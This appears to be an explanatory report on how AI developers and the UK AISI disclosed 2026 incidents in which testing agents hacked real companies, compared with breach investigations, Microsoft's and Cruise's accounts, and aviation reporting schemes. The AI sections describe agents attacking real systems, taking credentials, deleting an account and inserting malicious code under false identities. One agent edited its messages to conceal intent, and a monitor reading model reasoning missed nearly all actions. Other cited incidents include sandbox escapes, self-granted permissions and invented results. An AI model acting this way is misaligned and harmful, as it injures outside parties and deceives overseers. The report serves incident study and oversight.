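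Anthropic privately warned Irregular, which then warned its other clients. Meta and Google seem to have learned of their incidents this way rather than through searches of their own. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July. Irregular has said it notified all the relevant developers around then, so Meta probably heard at about the same time.

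This private route was quick because Irregular ran the shared environment and now knew which fault to look for, but it reached only Irregular's clients. Another testing company with the same weakness would have had to learn about it from Anthropic's public post.

### Four first accounts

Meta confirmed one breach on 5 August, after The Information reported it. Google confirmed three on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) appeared in early August, about a week after the institute discovered its own incident. The table uses the five questions for reading a statement to examine each organisation's first account.

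| Question | Anthropic | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it name as the cause? | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and a misconfiguration | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Nothing directly, but it mentions changes to its partner's testing | Open internet access, weak monitoring, faulty instructions, a persistent agent |
| What does it leave out? | How it had trained the models; a deleted user account | Dates, monitoring, whether the model saw that its target was real | Monitoring, and how long the attacks lasted | Some real-world effects, left to a technical report |
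| What prompted it, and how late was it? | Its own search; six days after finding the incidents | A press report; probably about a week after Irregular's warning | A press inquiry; about seven weeks after Irregular's warning | Its own alarm; about a week after the alarm |
| What did the organisation correct? | What Claude had believed, and the number of incidents | Nothing known | Nothing known | Nothing known, though it published further tests in October |
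| Could others act on it? | Yes, by checking connections and stating which targets are off limits | Barely, beyond asking Irregular | Barely, beyond asking Irregular | Yes, by restricting internet access and watching tests live |

### Who misconfigured what

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI, describing its own breach in Irregular's tests, wrote of a misconfiguration in the testing environment but did not say who had made it. Anthropic described both a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and a misconfiguration that neither company had known about.

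The two words imply different remedies. If Irregular agreed to block internet access and then set up the network wrongly, someone should have tested the connection before the exercise began. If the two companies understood their agreement differently, the network may have worked as Irregular expected, and the agreement needed to be clearer.

Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that internet access had been unintentional, which suggests a simple mistake. But a source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described ambiguities between Irregular and the developers over tests that typically did have internet access. If so, the error may lie partly in the instructions telling the models that they had no access. In Anthropic's case, Anthropic supplied those instructions. The public evidence does not establish where the error lay.

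Journalists often assigned fault even when the company had not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, although Anthropic had not said whose it was. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise blamed Google's testing partner. Anthropic had written that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but many readers will have concluded that a contractor made a mistake.

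In its defence, Irregular told Reuters, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that Meta's incident was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". It promised a white paper on running such tests safely. In September it told Sabin that "all known issues on our end" had been resolved, which leaves open whether the developers had issues too.

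The word "misconfiguration" does correct an error, because no model had to break out of anything in Irregular's tests, unlike in OpenAI's. Moon's headline says Gemini escaped, and Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta about the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access.

The open connection was also a root cause by NASA's criterion, since the models could not have attacked anyone without it, but it was not the only one. In July Anthropic said the two companies had also missed chances to check every route to the internet beforehand, watch the tests as they ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic also thought Claude would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits.

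Outside specialists focused on monitoring. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that Anthropic's review was encouraging but that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice. The criticism looks stronger now that Anthropic has found a breach that went unnoticed from January to August.

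One of the misconfigurations was certainly Anthropic's. In the January incident, the agent accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but an error in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. The agent tried to quit seven more times. It also searched for other machines, found one belonging to an outsider and took administrator control of it.

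A working way to end the task might have prevented at least one other breach. The research model had begun searching the internet after the test environment automatically shut down its target at the 24-hour limit. When Anthropic later replayed this moment with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit within four turns every time. Another developer could add such an instruction in an afternoon, but would not think to do so after reading only that Irregular had misconfigured a network.

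### What Anthropic took back

A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real company's website, but not why the model kept attacking after seeing signs that the company was real. In its July post, Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.7 had continued despite such signs, and that Mythos 5 had considered that the company might be real but convinced itself otherwise. Anthropic still called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that these were part of the exercise.

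Anthropic changed its mind in September. The table sets four points in the July post beside its later findings.

| July post | September assessment |
|---|---|
| Claude attacked real systems because it took them for a simulation | Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
| The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real | When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time |
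| Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | It also downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user account |
| There were three incidents | There were four |

Anthropic had based its July explanation mainly on what the models wrote while they worked, but for the September assessment it ran experiments. In one, it showed each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. In another experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned the possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. It abandoned its plan to upload to PyPI only when a line of text stated outright that it was on the public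 internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack it. When Anthropic replayed the incident with a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero. Other developers could add similar prohibitions to their own tests, and the results also give them a reason to distrust a model's written account of what it believes.

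Companies should be careful with monitors that rely on a model's own reasoning about its actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

Anthropic's findings go beyond "misconfiguration" to how it trained Mythos 5. It made two versions of the model, one of which was also trained on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that this training made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable, so it released that one. It now says that leaving out the training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but the developer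 controls how a model is trained, and no contractor could have corrected this problem.

Anthropic had to correct its July post, but it had published the post within six days of finding the incidents, presented it as its current understanding and promised to update it. The post also disclosed facts about Opus 4.7 that undermined Anthropic's explanation. However, it stated what Claude had "believed" as fact, and it offered the newest model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism". In September Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided such strong claims. OpenAI had made a similar claim on 4 August, writing that its model had attacked a real website after "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment".

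Anthropic's remedies fit the September explanation better than the July one. Stricter rules for contractors would have been enough if a contractor's network settings had been the whole problem. Anthropic introduced such rules, but it also expanded its training, began testing models on impossible exercises before release, and built monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an automatically written summary, adds that Anthropic paused training. The newer models still have the problem to some extent. In simulated versions of the test, Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

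Anthropic found the January incident while gathering material for METR's inquiry, before the inquiry had properly begun. The inquiry's terms were broader than those of the outside review at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend, and to share records from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed its employees to give METR confidential information.

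Anthropic has been less open about whom its agents affected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the company declined to identify the hacked companies, which is reasonable if naming them might attract other attackers. In October it published a post about further activity by its agents, again without naming the websites. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, none of which the department processed. Secrecy is harder to justify in that case, because naming a website with a public form poses no obvious security risk.

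### Meta's missing retrospective

Meta's statement was far shorter than Anthropic's. Besides blaming Irregular, Meta said that its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". The comparison makes the breach sound familiar but explains little, because the earlier instances differed in important ways. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it realised that its target was real, while another carried on and deleted an account. Meta did not say which its model resembled. The Information's sources said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal environment.

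Two days later, Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, many of which a fuller statement would have answered. She asked when Meta had first detected the activity, whether anyone had been watching the test, what instructions the model had received and whether there had been earlier incidents. She also asked Meta to describe the "misconfiguration" and to reply in writing by 7 September.

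Meta had told Osmonbekov that it would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts". It is unclear whether Meta has done so, but if it has, the retrospective attracted much less notice than the promise. Willison's running log of such incidents, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), includes no retrospective from Meta up to 10 October, though this is weak evidence because the log is one person's selection.

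### Google's reason for staying quiet

Google told the Wall Street Journal that its incidents did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. In one case, the model guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used credentials found in a public collection of code. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

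Google's position has some merit. It had contacted the companies, and by 5 August three other developers had described the fault in Irregular's tests. Irregular says it then fixed the problem. A post from Google would have given other developers little new to check on their networks. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google kept the hacks quiet "for months", but Google had known about them for about seven weeks.

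But an incident can be informative even if it caused no harm. Other developers would want to know whether Gemini stopped by luck or reliably stops when it recognises a real target, and if it is reliable, how Google achieved that. Anthropic's research model also stopped, and only the later replays showed how unlikely this had been. Stopping "immediately" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it means immediately after the model recognises that the target is real. Anthropic's model recognised a real company more than 450 actions after it began breaking into outside systems, and Google has given no comparable figure.

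Google's silence also misled people about how common the problem was. On 6 August, after Meta's statement, Willison joked that Gemini needed to "catch up" with the other companies' models. By then, Google had known for about a week that Gemini had hacked three companies. Anyone comparing the developers' safety that month would probably have judged Google too favourably, and Anthropic too harshly for having looked for breaches and published what it found.

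When Google did confirm the incidents, its security executive Heather Adkins said that safe development was "critical" and that Google had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes". She did not describe those changes or mention any that Google had made itself.

### The institute that blamed its own decisions

AISI tests models for the British government and has no model to sell, but it still has a reputation for competence to protect. In its first account, it called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Even so, it gave a wider range of causes than any of the companies did in their first statements.

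From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code and, when challenged, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed only because the agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, set off a general security alarm. Staff shut down the tests within about an hour.

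AISI also listed a misconfiguration as a cause, but said it did not fully explain the breach. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going outside its limits, but agents had behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This admission is useful to any organisation that runs agents under rules written for an older model.

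The post said that the most serious attempts had failed and that a member of the public who was suspicious had opened the malicious code in an isolated environment. It did not mention that the agent briefly had access to that environment, which is shown in a diagram from the technical report that Willison reproduces. AISI did warn that some actions had limited real effects and referred readers to the technical report for them. As with OpenAI's documents of 26 August, the summary made the event look slightly tidier than it was.

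OpenAI published its own account on 4 August. It referred to Anthropic only as "another lab" and attributed the events to the test's settings combined with the models' advancing capabilities, which makes the bad behaviour sound almost like a strength. But OpenAI described its own model's two actions in more detail than AISI's post did. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public. The token was for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Companies checking for similar incidents would need to know that one agent can pick up credentials left behind by another.

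In October AISI published a further report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

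Anthropic's separate review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is blunter than AISI's own phrase in August, "potentially deceptive behaviours". The review also matters to readers of Anthropic's September assessment, which stated that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. That statement covered only the four incidents in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic had noted that it excluded AISI's incident. A reader who missed the note could have concluded that Claude models do not hide evidence of their actions.

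### Incidents that outsiders never hear about

Companies also know of misbehaviour that they do not announce. In May 2026, before any of these disclosures, METR published a study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves extra permissions, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information.

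METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some of the 44 cases came from public documents, some from private reports by the companies, and some from METR's own tests, in which agents had cheated. Many involved no harm to anyone outside, so they would count as near misses or not as incidents at all. The figure shows that companies hold relevant cases they have not published, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

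Even with its access, METR could learn only what the companies had noticed. Anthropic's breaches in January and April happened before the study came out, but Anthropic did not find them until July and August. Google's happened in May, and Google learned of them in late July. A law requiring every developer to report every known incident would not have revealed any of these breaches that spring.

Potential victims can also search for signs of a breach. After outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites for similar activity. According to Willison, the foundation reported in October that it had found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. It could look for these because the researchers had described where the agents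 wrote and what their messages looked like. The companies that Gemini broke into in May had no such description until Google contacted them.

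## What interviews and official inquiries found behind public accounts

When a company's statement gives no cause for an incident, readers cannot tell whether the company knew the cause and withheld it. Professional incident investigators and official inquiries with access to the company's records can sometimes say. Most of the evidence from these sources concerns cyber attacks by outsiders.

### How lawyers run a breach investigation

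After a cyber attack, an American company often calls a lawyer first, partly because legal privilege keeps certain material out of court. Privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with technical experts who help the lawyer. A related rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a company cannot withhold its server logs just because it emailed them to a lawyer.

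Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, report on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022. They spoke to 23 lawyers, as well as investigators from cybersecurity firms, insurers and regulators. The interviewees described a process that usually goes like this:

1. The lawyer hires the investigators. The law firm signs the contract together with the company, so that the work counts as help with legal advice. Many lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, although newcomers have to learn its network during an emergency.
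2. The lawyer controls who talks to whom. Investigators can usually make routine requests directly, but lawyers want to be present when anyone discusses the company's mistakes. Employees who know the systems best may have to leave a call once they have answered their questions.
3. The investigators write little down. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator put the share of cases with a formal report below 5%, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".
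4. The recommendations may never reach the security team in writing. Lawyers worry that a client will receive nine recommendations and adopt three, and that a plaintiff will use the other six against it after the next attack. They often pass the advice on by phone or in a memo of their own.

Investigators compared this last step to a game of telephone. One pointed out that nobody would read out 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. Spoken advice is also lost when the employees who heard it leave, and a security manager who wants money for repairs has no outside report to show the board.

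Other organisations learn even less. Insurers could compare thousands of attacks and work out which defences help, but they almost never receive written findings. One underwriter rebuilt an insurer's approach to ransomware from personal understanding, "not from real data". One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one.

Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had defended itself well, so the worst failures may be the least documented. If the booking vendor's lawyer told investigators not to write down that nobody had read a tester's warning, a later manager who wanted to publish a candid account might not know about the warning.

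Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. They found many of their interviewees through insurers' lists of approved law firms, did not interview companies' general counsel, and took notes instead of recording. But they sent a summary of their findings to everyone they interviewed and received only minor corrections. Lawyers do direct many investigations. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

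### Why lawyers became afraid of reports

When a company claims privilege over an investigator's report, a judge has to decide whether the work served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one. Most breach investigations serve both. Judges rejected the claim in three cases that Schwarcz and colleagues discuss:

| Case | What the company wanted to withhold | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
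| Capital One, 2020 | A report on the theft of 100 million customers' data | The bank had hired the same investigators before the breach, and dozens of technical employees received the report |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | A report on an attack on this law firm's own systems | The report recommended security improvements, and the firm shared it with its IT staff and the FBI |
| Rutter's, 2021 | A report on a suspected breach | The investigators worked alongside IT staff and gave the report directly to the company |

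A company that wants to prevent another attack should ask for recommendations and show them to its engineers, but in these cases doing so weakened the company's claim that the report was privileged. One lawyer recalled that there were written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. In a 2021 case about a breach at the hotel company Marriott, however, the judge treated a report as privileged even though it contained recommendations. A lawyer who can't predict the ruling may still decide that it is safest not to have a report written.

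### Lawyers' defence, and a proposed exchange

Lawyers reply that privilege lets people speak freely. An engineer who might have to defend every sentence in court has a reason not to admit a mistake. One lawyer said similarly of security checks before an attack that a company needs candour to improve, but a candid document gives plaintiffs a "roadmap". Early theories can also be wrong. At one company, the chief executive blamed the IT director's hacked computer until timestamps showed that the attack had begun earlier. Some lawyers added that investigators' recommendations can be generic or thinly disguised advertisements for further services.

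Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that lawsuits and regulators are straining legal privilege and exposing cyberattack victims to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that hackers had attacked.

The argument about candour is a stronger reason to protect what employees tell investigators than to keep the findings from the engineers who have to make the repairs. Schwarcz and colleagues also note that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. They suspect that some specialist law firms exaggerate the risk to keep lawyers in charge of the work.

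The Sedona Conference's *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019) proposed protecting cybersecurity work from disclosure in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer is involved. Schwarcz and colleagues think this goes too far, because it would also cover security work done before an attack. They found little evidence that fear of lawsuits was harming that work, and plaintiffs need records of it to show that a company was careless.

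They propose an exchange instead. The law would protect the response to an incident, whoever carried it out, and a company could share its findings with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose specified technical evidence, perhaps collected by software that preserves logs automatically. They would also consider barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after a breach as proof of earlier negligence. Without the disclosure requirement, the protection could make matters worse, since a careless company would keep its findings secret.

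### Microsoft's mistaken explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into more than 500 personal email accounts and accounts at 22 organisations. They read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) compares Microsoft's public explanation with what the company told the inquiry. The Board, a panel of government and private experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations and individual experts, and said Microsoft cooperated fully.

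| Date | What Microsoft told the public | What the Board learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | A crash in 2021 had saved the key in a memory snapshot, which the hackers had probably found | Microsoft had no evidence that any snapshot contained the key |
| November 2023 | No correction | Microsoft had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate |
| 5 March 2024 | No correction | Microsoft intended to update the post "in the near future" |
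| 12 March 2024 | It had not found a snapshot containing the key | Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key |

Microsoft had described the theft from the snapshot as the "most probable" explanation, which is the kind of label NASA allows. But it had stated as fact that the snapshot contained the key, and had said its technical investigation was finished when it was still testing 46 theories.

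When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It had already admitted the mistake itself to the Board and did not claim privilege over it. The report does not establish whether lawyers delayed the correction. Microsoft also said the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed and concluded that the company corrected them only after repeated questions.

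For six months, Microsoft's customers could reasonably believe that the company had found the leak and closed it, and they lacked the facts to judge whether their own email was safe. The Board does not identify any customer who suffered another break-in because of the mistake, so the known harm is limited to customers being less well informed.

Earlier in the investigation, Microsoft had been too cautious about contacting CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and waited until it was more certain of the facts. Its initial advice to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was too hasty, and led the centre to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The centre spent two days collecting devices from victims, and the theory proved wrong. The Board recommends that companies say what they know and what they don't, and promptly correct significant errors.

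The Board found several root causes, though it did not learn how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage, and it had no alarm for keys overdue for replacement. A separate flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business ones. The Board also asked Microsoft's competitors about their practices and published a list of safeguards that at least one competitor already used. Another cloud company could work through that list whether or not the snapshot theory was true.

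Even this inquiry could not establish when or how the key had left Microsoft's systems, because Microsoft had not kept the necessary logs. The State Department had discovered the intrusion only because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alerts. Most of the other victims had no such logs, and Microsoft could not supply them afterwards.

### What Cruise left the video to explain

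On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. Cruise told journalists that the other driver had launched the woman in front of its taxi, which had "braked aggressively". Cruise did not mention the dragging, and kept giving the same account after its staff learned that the taxi had dragged her.

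Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met state and federal officials on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise's representatives played a video, planning to let officials see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

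The omission hurt Cruise far more than disclosure would have. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though the business was also losing a lot of money.

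Other operators of driverless cars also had to wait for information they could use to test their own cars. The public learned about the dragging when California suspended Cruise's permits, three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise explained in a recall notice that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had pulled the car over when it should have stayed still.

A company that is vague in public may be no more forthcoming with its regulator. Cruise's written crash reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging. Its lawyers' findings did become public, however. Legal privilege belongs to the client, so a company can publish an investigation that its lawyers directed.

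### The end of the Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board no longer exists. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members, along with those of a separate board on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that the dismissals halted the Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had hacked American telephone companies.

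In May 2025, a group of senators asked the department to bring the Board back (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) also argued for keeping the Board's structure, with some improvements. The Board was still gone in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within days of one another. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) complained that the public had only "self-serving explanations", which might be accurate but would not be checked by any independent body.

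That same week, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Until Congress creates one, the closest equivalents for agent incidents are METR's reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on the companies' consent. California's attorney general can demand records without consent but is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and the lawsuit gives the company's lawyers more reason to be careful.

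### Whether AI companies investigate the same way

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that lawyers directed its investigation of an agent incident. In July, OpenAI told Forlini that it was reviewing the Hugging Face breach with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike as one of the advisers that checked its main findings. The report also mentions experts retained to assist counsel, the wording a company would use if it hoped to keep their work privileged. This suggests that lawyers had some part in the investigation, but not that they ran it or removed anything from the report. Companies have little reason to announce that lawyers are involved, so the other developers' silence is weak evidence that their investigations are run without them.

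Unlike most of the companies in the interviews, AI developers employ many people who can investigate an incident, and they do not depend on an insurer's list of law firms. Lawyers evidently did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing long accounts with specific remedies. An agent also leaves a detailed record of its commands and messages as it works, and a lawyer cannot make that record privileged afterward.

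Privilege is more likely to hide what people knew and decided. OpenAI has published a lot about its agents' behaviour, but much less about why its on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Explaining that decision would require interviews and internal messages, and the explanation could matter in the attorney general's lawsuit. There is no public evidence that lawyers caused this gap. But if OpenAI's lawyers follow the practice that Schwarcz and colleagues describe, the explanation may exist only in conversations, and the company's own staff could have trouble learning from it.

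## Whether protected reporting improves learning in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Many lawyers discourage written findings because a plaintiff might use them in court. One remedy is to limit how reports can be used. American aviation authorities have tried this since the 1970s, and some hospitals and other governments have adopted similar schemes. The schemes offer people who report a problem some mix of confidentiality and relief from punishment. They usually attract more reports, but it is much harder to tell whether they prevent accidents.

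### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

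The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself, with little success. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf. Anyone can file a report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an August 2026 article about AI incidents, the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina recalls filing one after clipping the corner of some controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and Accascina mistook an order to stay out for permission to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could have been dangerous elsewhere.

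Filing a report gives a pilot limited protection. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
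- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names left in. A similar scheme for AI agents would therefore protect the travel agency employee who stopped a bad deletion in time, but probably not the one whose agent deleted 140 real bookings.

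Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. They also remove anything else that could identify the reporter and eventually destroy the original form. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

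If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to make a repair. Los Angeles airport learned from one alert in 2023 and promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not recognise in bad weather. After another alert, an FAA official replied that the airport concerned already knew about the problem and had traced it to a controller's wrong instructions.

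By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports are still useful. NASA publishes a searchable database of reports and a monthly newsletter of lessons from them. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bars crews from unnecessary tasks and conversation during critical stages of a flight.

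### More reports are not the same as fewer accidents

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. This 22-fold increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous, or prove that it became safer. NASA's anniversary newsletter calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

Accident counts alone can't show whether protected reporting improves learning. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 101 airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 140 in 2024. The drop came with no obvious change in reporting rules, which suggests that the count can move a lot for other reasons. Aircraft design, training, weather and chance all affect it.

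Denmark offers better evidence that confidentiality affects whether people report. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

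The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001 to make reporting compulsory and give immunity to people who reported their own mistakes. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* says that anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

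The Danish parliament introduced the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the rise in reports after 2001 doesn't show which of them mattered most. The earlier fall in reports is more informative because it followed a loss of confidentiality. Neither change shows how many collisions the extra reports prevented.

A fall in reports can be just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a decline in reports to its voluntary programme as an encouraging sign that members have reduced risks. The foundation also plans to check for "Reporting Fatigue", which would mean the same problems were still occurring but people had stopped reporting them.

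### What happens when hospitals stop blaming staff

Hospital studies have the same difficulty. *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* found that reported adverse events rose after a hospital introduced a liability-free reporting system. The hospital had also set up a team to improve nursing, so the immunity may not explain the whole rise. *Patient safety in the operating room* concluded that a rise in reports reflected a greater willingness to report rather than more incidents. A company that punished managers whenever reported incidents increased would therefore discourage the reporting it needed.

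A legal duty to report may produce few reports if staff don't trust the system. *Culture of Blame* describes a national system in which the law required hospitals to report adverse events. In 2014, only 49 of 63 hospitals sent complete reports to the responsible agency, and hospitals reported just 17 events of the most serious types. The researchers attribute this to staff's fear of punishment and stigma, which is plausible, though they inferred the cause partly from surveys at two hospitals.

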